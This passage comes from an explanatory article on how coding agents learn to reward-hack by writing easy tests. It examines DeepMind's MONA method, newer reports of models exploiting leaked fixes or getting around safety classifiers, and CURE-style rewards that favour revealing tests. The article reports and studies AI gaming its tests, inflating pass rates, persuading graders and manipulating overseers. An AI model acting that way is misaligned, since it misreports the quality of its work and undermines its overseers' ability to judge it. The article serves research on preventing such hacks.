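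The agents' returns rose to a high level during training, but their programs did poorly on the held-out tests. Other agents were trained on the same rewards, but their tests were not credited for the code's later score. These agents had lower returns and wrote better programs. Since the rewards were identical, this is good evidence for the premise about credit.

### Objections to the experiment

The prompt was unusual. It told the agent that it was "a bad programmer" and should write an incorrect solution, because Gemini models had already had so much training on similar problems that further training would otherwise have produced no visible improvement. Farquhar and colleagues concede that the prompt probably affects exploration and learning in subtle ways. It could encourage the hack, since an agent told to do badly may be more willing to try weak tests, and easy tests raise the reward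 more when the code is bad. However, they report that ordinary reinforcement learning also led to the hack with a default prompt, so the hack did not depend on the unusual prompt, though that prompt may have changed how quickly the hack appeared.

The prompt for the implementation stage included the original problem but described it as "specified by a set of unit tests". An agent that treats its tests as the full specification and writes the shortest program that passes them is arguably following the prompt.

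The length penalty is a more serious complication. The researchers used it to discourage hard-coding. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah explain in a post about the paper that some agents wrote a long if-else statement with a special case for each test, and that the penalty made this not worthwhile. But it also rewards the agent for choosing tests that a very short program can pass. The researchers call the penalty small, although they give its typical size as 0.2 to 1.0 and passing every test earns only 1.

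An agent that always programs correctly and needs 300 characters to solve a problem passes all its demanding tests but loses 0.6 for length. If it instead writes easy tests and a 35-character function that returns a constant, it still passes everything and loses only 0.07. Easy tests therefore raise even a perfect programmer's reward by 0.53, which a test score with a weight of 0.1 cannot offset. Farquhar and colleagues say that the length penalty probably made the hack particularly strong in the sorting example. Without the penalty, easy tests would still help an agent whose code is often wrong, but the experiment does not show how much of the hacking would remain.

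In early versions of the environment, the model hardly ever tried this kind of hack, and ordinary reinforcement learning produced well-behaved agents. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah write that they "jumped through a lot of hoops" to get reward hacking to appear with simple training and to make it easy to observe. An incentive to hack can evidently exist for a whole training run without having much effect. The ten seeds make it unlikely that the final result was a fluke, but they all share one model, one dataset and one set of prompts, which the researchers had adjusted until hacking appeared. The experiment is therefore good evidence that ordinary training can produce this hack, but not a reliable guide to how often it would.

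How a stronger model would behave is hard to predict. Gemini 1.5 Flash was a small model even in 2024, and current models would solve nearly all of these exercises honestly, so easy tests would improve their pass rates very little. But developers train stronger models on harder problems, where honest attempts still fail. A stronger model may also be better at finding tests that look reasonable but are easy to pass, like the single-word inputs in the capitalisation problem, which an overseer would find much harder to notice than ten copies of one test.

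Lindner told Filan that one big critique of the environments is that nobody would try to build a better coding agent this way, because a developer who had trusted tests for these exercises would use them as the reward. The researchers reply that the exercises stand in for work that has no such tests, such as a large software project or a piece of research. They chose problems with trusted tests so they could measure the damage.

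That is a fair defence of using short exercises, but not of every design choice, because a developer who depended on an agent's tests would have good reason to have the grader assess coverage and to give the grader's score more than a tenth of the weight. Lindner agrees that the work needs more realistic demonstrations. The team began with more complex versions of the coding task, but the agents of the time explored too few sensible strategies for the training to work.

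### Evidence from newer models

There is little independent evidence. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) builds on the code Google DeepMind released for the camera gridworld. In the published data Heath examined, ordinary reinforcement learning ended with a hacking rate of 91.5%, but this figure comes from DeepMind's own stored results rather than a new full-length training run. It supports the general claim that delayed credit can produce multi-step hacks, though Heath did not repeat the test-writing experiment.

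AI companies report reward hacking by newer coding models, but mostly in forms other than writing easy tests. In a forum post, Taucher (2025) quotes the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4 models, which describes how the models were tested and their risks. The card's examples of reward hacking are hard-coding expected values and writing solutions too specific to the tests. The executive summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions occasional attempts to get around safety classifiers or network restrictions, usually to complete a user's task, but does not mention easy tests.

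The most common complaint in 2026 is that agents look up the answer. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a model trained with large-scale reinforcement learning, describes agents that downloaded the published fix for a bug instead of repairing it themselves. The developers removed leaked solutions from the training environments, then used a "hack agent" to search for any that remained. Cursor, which makes a coding editor, compared models under a standard test set-up and a stricter one. Claude Opus 4.8 at its maximum setting passed 91.2% of tests in the first and 82.0% in the second. Cursor concludes that hacking is far more common in newer models than in older ones, although GPT models did not show the same increase. These agents exploited access to known fixes, so the figures are weak evidence of what they would do if they wrote the tests.

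*The Verification Horizon* (2026) treats reward hacking as a special kind of false positive (an incorrect solution that passes the tests). Ordinary false positives arise passively from gaps in the tests, while in reward hacking the agent actively exploits something such as leaked information. This distinction works well when someone else supplies the tests, but less well when the agent writes them. The agent's training can then create the gaps, so a test suite that looks careless may be the result of optimisation.

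Even when agents cannot weaken the tests, passing them can be a poor guide to quality. *SpecBench* (2026) gives coding agents validation tests, then measures the gap between their programs' pass rates on those tests and on held-out tests that combine several features in realistic ways. The 90th-percentile gap grows by 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in lines of code. The benchmark supplies both sets of tests, so the gap is not caused by agents writing easy ones. This suggests that tests written by agents could miss more of the important behaviour in larger projects.

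*Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes an everyday case that shows what such a suite might look like. An app's project instructions told Claude to write a test for every new user-facing feature. Claude wrote 113 new tests, covering tournaments, badges, tutorials and much else, but none of them tested submitting a post. The app's 11 tests of posts checked only that posts displayed properly. So many tests could easily reassure someone who did not check what was missing. Nothing in this anecdote indicates that a training reward caused the omission, and human programmers leave similar gaps.

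The closest parallel to the DeepMind result is an argument in *Code-A1*. Wang and colleagues argue that a model trained to write both code and tests will write trivial tests if it can see its own code while writing them, because the reward for passing code makes up for any penalty on weak tests. The same calculation gave easy tests a return of 1.0 against 0.7, even when the grader scored them at zero.

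## Rewarding the tests separately from the code

Writing easy tests raises an agent's reward because ordinary reinforcement learning credits the test-writing stage with the score that the code gets later. Farquhar and colleagues built a training method that withholds this credit, called MONA, for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The optimization is myopic, or short-sighted, because MONA trains each step only on the reward for that step. Foresight comes from an approval reward, which is a score from an overseer (a person or another model) for how useful the step looks for the rest of the task. The overseer gives this score without seeing what the step leads to.

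### Training on one step at a time

Let $s_i$ be the situation an agent faces at step $i$, which for a coding agent is the text in front of it, and let $a_i$ be what it does there. Ordinary reinforcement learning looks for the behaviour that maximises

$$r(s_i, a_i) + \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T} \gamma^{\,j-i}\, r(s_j, a_j)\right],$$

where $T$ is the last step, $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the ways the run could continue, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that can make distant rewards count for less. MONA replaces the whole sum of future rewards with the overseer's approval. It maximises

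$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i),$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the approval reward.

Without approval, a purely myopic agent has no reason to take steps that are only rewarded later. In the small grid where an agent pushes boxes into a hole, walking up to a box earns no reward, and agents trained without approval needed a longer horizon to solve the task. Approval gives the agent a reason to take useful preparatory steps, but only when the overseer can see how they help.

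The change to the training code is small. The agent completes its runs as before, and in the implementation stage it still reads the tests it wrote. Before the policy update, the training program cuts each run into one-step episodes and adds the approval reward to each, unless the reward already includes it. An ordinary policy-gradient update then treats the pieces as separate runs. In the two-stage task, the credit becomes

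$$G_{\text{tests}} = w R_T, \qquad G_{\text{code}} = R_c .$$

In the test-writing experiment, Farquhar and colleagues treat the grader's score for the tests as the approval reward instead of adding a separate one, since the tests matter only for the code they lead to. The reward for the code is still its pass rate on the agent's own tests.

### What happens to the easy tests

In the earlier example, the agent's code passed 60% of a demanding suite and all of an easy one, so ordinary training gave the suites rewards of 0.7 and 1.1. Under MONA, the pass rates don't count toward the suites' rewards, so both suites receive $0.1 \times 1 = 0.1$.

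Demanding tests now win whenever the grader scores them higher, however small the difference. The table repeats the earlier cases under both methods.

| Grader's score, demanding tests | Grader's score, easy tests | Ordinary credit, demanding / easy | MONA credit, demanding / easy | MONA favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.70 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.00 | demanding |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.70 / 1.05 | 0.10 / 0.05 | demanding |
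| 1 | 0.9 | 0.70 / 1.09 | 0.10 / 0.09 | demanding |
| 1 | 1 | 0.70 / 1.10 | 0.10 / 0.10 | neither |
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.69 / 1.10 | 0.09 / 0.10 | easy |

The weight $w$ no longer affects which suite wins. It only sets how strongly training shapes the tests compared with the code.

MONA stops the code's reward from favouring easy tests, but it doesn't reward coverage. With a grader that checks only validity and correctness, MONA would still favour easy tests slightly, because demanding tests are more likely to contain mistakes. Even a slight preference would matter under GRPO, which divides by the spread of rewards within the group. If a group contains two suites with credits of 0.09 and 0.10, their advantages are −1 and +1, the same as for credits of 0.69 and 1.10. A developer who wants broad tests therefore needs a grader that rewards coverage, or a direct measure of how many wrong programs the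 tests reject.

Filan pressed David Lindner on whether an agent that gains nothing from writing better tests might drift towards trivial ones anyway, since those are the shortest and simplest to write. Lindner replied that models do not start out writing trivial tests, and that equal rewards give them no incentive to change. He put more weight on the grader probably preferring fuller tests. He considered this preference realistic because the grader stands in for a person who cannot judge tests well but would find ten copies of the same test odd. That is a fair model of a human overseer, but it means the experiment's success may depend on a preference that nobody instructed the grader to have and nobody measured.

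A less drastic change to the credit would not be enough. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), a survey, describes work on models trained with a score for each reasoning step. That work identified summing later rewards as a main cause of reward hacking, and reduced the hacking by crediting each step with the minimum of the rewards instead. Suppose the test score and the code score had equal weight, and the grader gave both suites full marks. The minimum would be 0.6 for the demanding suite and 1 for the easy one, so the easy suite would still earn more credit. To reverse that, the grader would have to score the easy suite below 0.6, whereas MONA only requires it to score the easy suite lower than the demanding one.

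### The incentive theorem

In the causal diagram, an ordinary agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an incentive to control only the state its action immediately produces and the two rewards for that step. This is because the agent maximises only that step's rewards, which later states and rewards cannot affect. A test writer trained with MONA therefore has an incentive to influence its tests and the grader's score for them, but not the program or its pass rate.

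The theorem concerns incentives and does not guarantee behaviour, even if training works perfectly. An agent can set up a hack by accident if the first step of the hack also scores well on its own. A model might also have picked up goals or habits elsewhere that lead it to hack even when the reward does not encourage it.

A small counterexample from the paper shows why it is hard to prove anything stronger. An agent chooses between two paths of three steps. Lindner told Filan the rewards were roughly +1, −10 and +100 on one path and −1, +10 and −100 on the other. An agent that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. An agent that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with +9, takes the second path and ends with −91. Looking further ahead can therefore lower the total, and a short horizon does not rule out every long plan. Lindner said the team never found assumptions it was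 happy with that would yield a guarantee.

Farquhar and colleagues think a myopic agent is highly unlikely to find a long hack by chance. That is plausible for an elaborate scheme, but less reassuring for easy tests, which are among the simplest suites a model can write and which a strict correctness grader slightly favors.

### Lower returns, better programs

In the test-writing experiment, agents trained with MONA earned lower returns but wrote better programs than agents trained without it. Both groups had the same problems, prompts, grader and rewards, so none of these explains the difference. The paper shows the returns and held-out scores as training curves and doesn't give exact scores in the text, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size.

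The lower return is expected, since MONA does not try to maximise the total. But a developer without held-out tests who compared the two agents by measured reward would choose the wrong one.

The agents' outputs show the difference early in training. On the capitalisation problem, the ordinary agent tested only single words and empty text, while the MONA agent also tested several phrases and sentences, single letters and a single space. One of the MONA agent's tests was wrong, because it expected the last letters of "is" and "string" in "This is a test string" to stay in lower case. But a program that capitalised only the first and last letters of the whole text would still have failed the suite. On the sorting problem, the ordinary agent eventually wrote a program that returned its input unchanged, while the MONA agent wrote `sorted(A)`. The MONA agent's programs kept improving throughout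 training.

Both kinds of agent tried the hack during training, so the MONA agents did not avoid it just because they never found it. A test in the box-pushing grid supports this. Training started from an agent that always blocked the camera, and MONA removed the habit in about as many steps as it took to teach the intended behaviour from scratch. The changed incentives must explain that result, because guiding exploration could not keep the agent from finding a hack it already used.

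A clear weakness of the evidence that MONA improves programs is that it comes from agents whose prompt told them to program badly. With the default prompt, MONA agents avoided the hack but learned nothing new, because the model could already solve problems of this kind. It is not yet known whether MONA can teach a model to write better tests for problems at the edge of its ability.

### When approval depends on results

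Farquhar and colleagues found that trying the tests out, instead of guessing how useful they are, can bring the hack back, even though it is an obvious way to improve the grader.

Their evidence comes from a different two-step task, in which an agent summarises an invented loan application and then uses the summary to accept or reject the loan. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's nationality perfectly predicted the rewarded decision, and a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Ordinary agents learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone, while MONA agents did not. The researchers then changed the approval by passing each summary to a frozen model, one that training no longer updates, and using the reward for its decision as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to convey nationality through tone, and the frozen model's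 decisions followed. Separating the agent from its own later step had achieved little, because the agent could influence the frozen model's decision instead.

The same thing would probably happen with tests. Suppose a frozen coder wrote a program for each suite, and the suite's approval was the share of its tests that the program passed. If the coder passed 60% of demanding tests and 100% of easy ones, easy tests would again have the full 0.4 advantage.

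Farquhar and colleagues describe several ways to produce approval. The table lists them roughly from safest to least safe, with a test-writing example of each.

| How the overseer decides | For a test suite | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Predicts whether the step would help the overseer finish the task | A programmer asks whether these tests would help in writing the program | Excludes plans that the overseer could not carry out |
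| Predicts how useful the step is, given that the agent will continue | A grader reads the tests and scores them | The grader can misjudge them |
| Relies on a stronger forecaster, such as a prediction market | Traders bet on the code's final score | Traders who notice that easy tests raise the score will bet on them |
| Finishes the task and uses the reward | A programmer writes code and reports its pass rate | Easy tests raise this pass rate too |
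| Lets the agent finish in a simulator and uses the reward | The agent writes code in a sandbox, which returns the pass rate | Nearly the same incentives as ordinary training |
| Replays the real run and uses its reward | The code's actual pass rate becomes the approval | Identical to ordinary training |

The researchers expect that predicting the step's usefulness will often be the right choice, and they did this in the main experiments. A simulator offers some protection for physical tasks, because an agent cannot learn to exploit what the simulator leaves out, but it offers almost none for code, because a sandbox runs a program much as any other computer would.

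Rewarding the agent for its pass rate on its own tests is harmful because easy tests inflate that rate. Scoring the tests by running them against programs chosen in advance is safer, because the agent's later code then can't affect the score.

### Hacks inside a single step

MONA does not address hacks that fit inside one step. In the implementation stage, the agent can still hard-code the expected outputs. In the test-writing stage, it still has an incentive to make its tests look good to the grader even if they aren't, and it might add comments claiming that every input covers a rare case. Farquhar and colleagues note that an overseer could ask the agent to explain its action before approving it, but they warn that asking for explanations makes such persuasion more likely.

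*Lean4AgenticRL* (2026), a paper on rewarding the individual steps of agents, describes a reward for making repeated attempts to fix and retry, with a language model judging whether the agent did so. An agent could fool this judge by running the same test command several times. To prevent this, the paper uses simple automatic checks for patterns such as repeated commands and commands that do nothing. A step that breaks one of these rules scores −1 and any other step scores 0, so an agent gains no reward for passing the checks. A similar check for duplicate tests would catch ten copies of [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] but miss nine different single-word tests in the capitalisation problem.

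Farquhar and colleagues argue that hacks within one step are at least easier to find, because a single step gives the agent fewer ways to mislead an overseer and less chance to reach situations that people do not understand. This seems right for test writing, since if an agent writes the same test ten times, anyone who reads the tests can see the fault without looking at the program.

The argument depends on how much happens in a step. The researchers advise making each step the largest unit an overseer can evaluate accurately. Lindner added that a step should be too short for the model to cause catastrophic harm or set up a plan people could not reverse. If one step included both the tests and the code, the pass rate would become part of that step's reward and MONA would be no different from ordinary training. MONA therefore needs the tests and the code to be written in separate steps, but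 real coding agents alternate between them. They write a test, run it, change the program and then change the test. To use MONA, a developer would have to freeze the test suite before the implementation stage or get separate approval for each later change.

Training can instead count rewards a few steps ahead and rely on approval to account for later effects. In the box-pushing grid, longer horizons improved performance until they were long enough for the agent to discover that it could block the camera. With a camera that was harder to block, longer horizons became safe. Developers usually don't know how many steps the shortest hack takes. Exploiting easy tests takes two steps, writing the tests and then the code, so any horizon that covers both brings the problem back.

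### Can the overseer's foresight mislead it?

Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training would not prevent long-term manipulation. In the version Filan put to Lindner, an AI writes a book one paragraph at a time, and a person approves each paragraph by imagining how the book will continue. Suppose the imagined book contains propaganda for AI, and the person either is persuaded by it or notices only that the book will sell. The first paragraph then earns approval because of where it leads, just as it would if a later reward were passed back to it.

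Lindner accepted that such a strategy could be optimal under MONA, but thought training was much less likely to find it. Training improves a model in small steps, and each step towards the manipulation would have to look better to the overseer than an honest alternative. Filan offered a counterexample in which an AI makes slightly intoxicating chemicals. The overseer predicts that the chemicals will make them feel pleasantly woozy and approve, so they approve now, and each stronger version earns a little more approval. Lindner knew of no reason this couldn't happen, and saw it as a case of the outcome leaking into the approval.

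They agreed on which overseer would be most at risk, and their answer also applies to grading tests. The riskiest grader is one that correctly predicts a high score for the code but does not work out why. A grader that never considers the code's score has no reason to prefer easy tests, and one that understands why easy tests lead to high scores will mark them down. Lindner expected the risky case to be uncommon, but for tests it seems easy to create, perhaps just by asking the grader whether a suite will help the agent succeed instead of whether the suite would expose a wrong program.

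Ngo also objected that an overseer who gives approval has to predict which actions will work, while ordinary reinforcement learning only requires somebody to recognise a good result. Farquhar and colleagues concede that MONA agents will miss some excellent plans, such as "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol. Top players at first took the move for a blunder, so an overseer would probably not have approved it. Filan, who follows computer Go, doubted the example, because Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. Lindner thought that a panel of experts who debated the move might have approved it, since people can evaluate many ideas they could not have come up with.

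In the paper's theory, if the approval for each step equals the reward an expert would earn from that point on, an agent that maximises the MONA objective perfectly does at least as well as the expert. If the expert's behaviour is the best possible, so is the agent's. Both results assume that the reward measures what people want.

Using MONA for test writing discards at least one useful source of information. The agent reads its own tests before it writes the program, so a test that clarifies an ambiguous request may lead to better code. Ordinary training would credit the test for that improvement, but MONA credits it only if the grader notices the test's value. That loss is probably worth accepting when the code's score is as easy to inflate as it was in the experiment.

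### How it differs from training on human ratings

MONA resembles reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a chatbot's answers and training favours answers with higher ratings. Lindner told Filan that RLHF as developers usually practise it "is kind of MONA already", because it optimises a single response at a time. MONA differs mostly in where developers apply the idea. They increasingly train agents on long tasks and reward the final result, which makes hacks over several steps possible. With MONA, a developer might let an agent work on a research task for an hour and then judge its approach, whereas ordinary training would let it work for a day and judge the outcome. MONA also keeps automatic rewards where they are useful, such as the pass rate in the implementation stage.

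MONA is easier to confuse with process supervision, which rewards an agent for each step. Lindner said that some people once used that term for the idea behind MONA, but that it now usually means rewarding individual steps while still optimising their sum. The ordinary agents in the test-writing experiment were trained this way and still wrote easy tests.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for 2025 systems. They judged the risks low enough for developers to watch for reward hacking and correct it, and they were thinking mainly of future agents whose plans people cannot follow. The case for MONA seems stronger when an agent writes the tests that reward it. The hack in their experiment made the programs worse, and the grader was already in place, so they only had to stop passing the code's reward back to the tests. Lindner acknowledged that good approval would be expensive to produce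 in other tasks.

### Learned approval

Real overseers make mistakes, and there is little evidence on how many MONA can tolerate. In the box-pushing grid, Farquhar and colleagues computed approval from an agent that already behaved as intended, then added random noise. Even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon at which the trained agent did the task without hacking. Lindner had expected the noise to do more damage, but also described random errors as fairly harmless. Consistent errors would be more worrying, such as those of a test grader that rewards correctness but ignores coverage.

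In March 2026 Heath tried using learned models to give approval, again in the box-pushing grid and not in test writing. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of agents' behaviour, one to predict whether a run would end as intended and the other whether it would end in hacking, and used the difference between the two predictions as the approval.

| Training | Runs that ended in hacking | Runs that ended as intended | Source of the figures |
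|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% | Google DeepMind's stored results |
| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% | Google DeepMind's stored results |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% | Heath's own run |

The zero in the last row means little because the agent rarely completed the task in any way, and an agent that can hardly push a box into a hole has few opportunities to cheat. Heath trained it for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiments, and ran most configurations with a single random seed. Longer training might have produced a competent agent or brought the hacking back. Heath acknowledges both possibilities and says the learned approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything.

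*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a survey from April 2026, still lists MONA among the methods for dealing with deceptive agents. But no one appears to have published a trial of it on a realistic coding agent, although Lindner thought in 2025 that one would already be much easier to run than when the team began.

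## Rewarding tests that tell right programs from wrong ones

MONA stops an agent from gaining by writing easy tests, but it teaches the agent to write demanding ones only if the grader prefers them. For problems with known solutions, a developer can run each test on programs already known to be correct or incorrect, and reward tests that the correct programs pass and the incorrect ones fail, instead of relying on a grader's opinion.

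### Why rewarding correctness is not enough

The simplest reward of this kind gives a test 1 if every right program passes it and 0 otherwise. A test with a wrong expected output earns nothing, because right programs fail it. But the reward ignores wrong programs, so an easy test and a demanding one both earn 1 if they are correct. Suppose a model predicts the right output for 95% of easy inputs and 70% of demanding ones. Its easy tests earn 0.95 on average and its demanding tests earn 0.70, so training moves the model towards easy tests.

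*Correct Tests Are Not Enough* (Liang, Gan and colleagues, 2026) reports this shift in Qwen3.5-9B, an open 9-billion-parameter model trained to write five tests for a programming problem from its description alone. Fifty training steps with a reward mainly for valid inputs and correct outputs raised the share of correct tests from 28.59% to 47.04%, but the share of wrong programs that the test inputs could have exposed fell from 24.06% to 21.60%. Part of the gain in correctness probably came from the model choosing easier inputs.

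Rewarding a test for the share of *all* sampled programs that pass it is worse, because a test that every program passes earns the maximum reward. Nunez and Najafirad (2026), in *Information-Gain Rewards over Diversity-Pruned Tests*, call the resulting drift towards trivial tests "permissiveness collapse".

### How CURE works

CURE is the method that Wang and colleagues used in 2025 to train one model to write both programs and tests. For each training problem, it works as follows:

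1. The model writes 16 programs and, in separate answers, 16 tests.
2. A computer runs every program on every generated test and on the trusted tests that come with the problem.
3. A program counts as right if it passes all the trusted tests, and as wrong otherwise.
4. Each program earns a reward equal to the number of trusted tests it passes. Each generated test earns a reward for accepting right programs and rejecting wrong ones.
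5. The training program compares programs with programs and tests with tests, as in GRPO, and updates the same model on each group in turn.

CURE scores programs only on trusted tests, so a program gains nothing if the model's own tests are easy. This removes the incentive behind the hack in the DeepMind experiment, but it requires trusted tests. The CURE paper stresses that the method needs no reference solutions, but *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) points out that it still depends on reference information, since the trusted tests are used to label the programs and to set the rewards for writing both programs and tests.

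### How tests help choose a program

The reward for tests comes from a calculation about choosing between programs. Suppose there is one right program and one wrong one, and the program that passes more of the model's tests wins. Three probabilities matter:

- $p_u$ is the chance that a generated test is correct.
- $p_{01}$ is the chance that a wrong program passes a correct test.
- $p_{00}$ is the chance that a wrong program passes an incorrect test.

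A right program passes every correct test and fails every incorrect one. It therefore gains a point on its rival when a test is correct and the wrong program fails it. It loses a point when a test is incorrect and the wrong program passes it. Its average lead per test is

$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00}.$$

If $\mu$ is positive, the right program's chance of winning approaches 1 as the number of tests grows.

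Suppose 80% of tests are correct, and wrong programs pass 90% of correct tests and 10% of incorrect ones. Then $\mu = 0.8 \times 0.1 - 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.06$. If more demanding tests lower the 90% to 40%, $\mu$ rises to $0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.1 = 0.46$. Making every test correct but leaving the pass rate at 90% would raise $\mu$ only to 0.10.

Wang and colleagues prove that with $m$ tests the right program wins with a probability of at least

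$$1 - e^{-\mu^2 m/8}.$$

To guarantee 95%, this bound requires about 6,700 tests when $\mu = 0.06$ and about 110 when $\mu = 0.46$. Both numbers are far too high because the proof allows for much larger changes than a single test can cause. A standard, tighter version of the same inequality replaces the 8 with a 2 and needs a quarter as many tests. Calculating the probabilities directly gives fewer than 100 tests in the first case and six in the second. The bound is more useful for comparing suites than for deciding how many tests to write.

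The calculation also treats tests as independent and uses average probabilities. A program with a rare bug may pass far more correct tests than the average wrong program. In this example, $\mu$ is negative for a wrong program that passes more than 97.5% of correct tests, and adding tests of the same kind then makes the wrong choice more likely.

### The reward for a single test

CURE estimates $\mu$ for each test from the table of results. Let $W$ be the number of wrong programs in the sample and $w_k$ the number of them that pass test $k$. Let $a_k$ be 1 if every right program passes the test and 0 otherwise. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is

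$$R_k = a_k W - w_k .$$

Where the formula here has $a_k$, the paper's printed formula has a product over all the programs, but the paper's explanation shows that only the right programs should count. A test that every right program passes therefore earns a point for each wrong program it rejects. A test that at least one right program fails loses a point for each wrong program it accepts. The table gives the rewards for a sample of 10 right and 6 wrong programs.

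| Test | Right programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward for correctness alone | CURE's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything passes | 10 | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Catches four wrong programs | 10 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Rejects a right program, accepts all the wrong ones | 9 | 6 | 0 | −6 |
| Everything fails | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

CURE gives an easy test a reward of 0, but this doesn't always discourage it. If a group contained only these four tests, the average reward would be −0.5, so the easy test would score above average and training would make it slightly more likely. The same is true of the test that every program fails, even though its expected output is wrong.

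The reward also depends on which programs the model writes. If all 16 are right, $W$ and $w_k$ are both zero, so every test earns 0 and the model learns nothing about testing. This will happen more often as the model gets better at programming, unless the developer supplies harder problems or wrong programs from elsewhere. If all 16 are wrong, there is no right program to expose an incorrect test. Applied literally, the rule would give the highest reward to a test that every program fails, so the developer has to leave such problems out.

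When the trusted tests are weak, CURE can penalise a new test for being more thorough than they are. Suppose one of the ten "right" programs has a bug that the trusted tests miss. A new test that exposes this bug and catches five of the six known wrong programs earns −1, less than an easy test. This penalty probably matters most for problems with only a few trusted tests.

### What CURE achieved

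Wang and colleagues trained the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct for 350 steps on about 4,500 problems. Averaged over both models and five benchmarks, the share of correct tests rose by 37.8 percentage points. The share of problems solved with a single program rose by 5.3 points. When the model wrote 16 programs and chose one using 16 of its own tests, the share of problems solved rose by 9.0 points.

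The larger model's testing improved most on Codeforces problems, where its share of correct tests rose from 20.7% to 82.3%. It still solved only 12.1% of these problems with a single program, up from 7.3%. Writing a correct test can be much easier than solving the problem, particularly if the model chooses a simple input. The prompt encouraged this by telling the model to start from "an input you can reliably handle" and to redesign the input if it was unsure of the output.

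For example, one of the trained model's tests in the paper is correct but misses the most likely mistake. The problem is to find which numbers occur most often in a list and add up how many times they occur. In the list [1, 2, 2, 3, 1, 4], the numbers 1 and 2 each occur twice, so the answer is 4. The model's test uses a list with one 1, two 2s, three 3s and four 4s, and expects the answer 4. A program that ignores ties and returns only the highest count would also return 4 and pass.

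An ablation, which changes one part of a method to see what it contributes, compared CURE's reward with a reward for correctness alone. After 100 steps with the larger model, wrong programs passed 36.5% of correct tests under CURE's reward and 42.2% under the simpler one. They passed 9.1% and 14.7% of incorrect tests, respectively. If 70% of tests were correct in both cases, $\mu$ would be about 0.42 with CURE's reward and 0.36 with the simpler one, and CURE would need about a quarter fewer tests. This is a useful gain, though the simpler reward did not lead to trivial tests within 100 steps. The paper also reports that training only the coder did not make the tests more accurate, and that fine-tuning the model on its successful samples worked less well than reinforcement learning.

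The tests also helped with programs by other models. A 4-billion-parameter model trained with CURE wrote tests for choosing among 16 programs by GPT-4o-mini. Choosing with these tests solved 5.5 percentage points more problems on average than choosing with GPT-4o-mini's own tests. With GPT-4.1-mini, a stronger coder, the gain was 1.8 points.

### Grading programs instead of calling them right or wrong

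Nunez and Najafirad keep CURE's basic design but label each program with the share of trusted tests it passes. They reward a test for its mutual information with these labels, which measures how much the test's result reveals about a program's quality:

$$I(E; y) = \sum_{e,v} P(e,v)\log\frac{P(e,v)}{P(e)\,P(v)},$$

where $e$ is pass or fail and $v$ is the program's label. A test earns this amount only if better programs tend to pass it, and otherwise earns zero.

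The change addresses two of CURE's weaknesses. Even if no program is fully right, a test can earn a reward for separating a program that passes six of seven trusted tests from one that passes two. The reward also still works when an occasional label is wrong. If the same 16 programs are labeled simply right or wrong, a test that catches four of the six wrong ones earns about 0.47 bits. The thorough test that exposed the hidden bug earns about 0.42 bits, compared with −1 under CURE.

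Nunez and Najafirad also remove tests that repeat an input or give the same pattern of passes and failures as another test. CURE scores each test separately, so ten copies of a good test each get the full score.

Their 7-billion-parameter model, writing one program per problem, solved an average of 35.94% of problems across five benchmarks, compared with 34.52% for CURE's model of the same size. At 14 billion parameters, the scores were 42.90% and 42.14%. These small differences are weak evidence that the new reward is better. The CURE scores match those in the original CURE paper, which used different numbers of evaluation problems for two of the benchmarks.

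### Correct tests or revealing ones?

Inputs that expose bugs often have outputs that are hard to predict. In *Learning to Generate Unit Tests for Automated Debugging*, Prasad, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2025) measured this trade-off on 170 faulty programs that passed between 50% and 95% of their tests. They either asked models for any valid test, or showed them the faulty program and asked for a test it would fail.

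They then developed UTGen, a training method that starts from correct programs. A model introduces a bug into each program and proposes inputs, and the method keeps the inputs that produce different outputs in the two versions. The correct program's output becomes the expected output, and the model writes an explanation of it. The researchers fine-tuned models on these examples, without reinforcement learning.

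| Model | Source of the tests | Input exposes the fault | Expected output is correct | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Asked for any valid test | 26.27% | 57.25% | 13.53% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Asked for a test that the program fails | 39.80% | 40.78% | 14.71% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | UTGen | 41.96% | 58.04% | 20.20% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Asked for any valid test | 25.29% | 47.25% | 11.37% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | Asked for a test that the program fails | 51.96% | 48.43% | 29.41% |
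| Qwen2.5 32B | UTGen | 56.08% | 59.22% | 34.71% |

When asked for revealing tests, the smaller model wrote better inputs but worse expected outputs, so it produced hardly any more useful tests. The expected outputs of the larger model and GPT-4o did not get worse. Whether the outputs get worse therefore seems to depend on how well a model can work out the answers to harder inputs. All these models saw the faulty program when they wrote revealing tests, which an agent that writes its tests before the program cannot do.

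In a 2026 experiment, Liang and colleagues tried a reward mainly for correctness and another meant to encourage both qualities. The latter has two extra terms, based on a fixed collection of wrong programs. One term counts the wrong programs that the suite's correct tests catch. The other counts those that the suite's inputs would catch if all the expected outputs were right, so the model gets some credit for a good input even when it predicts the wrong output.

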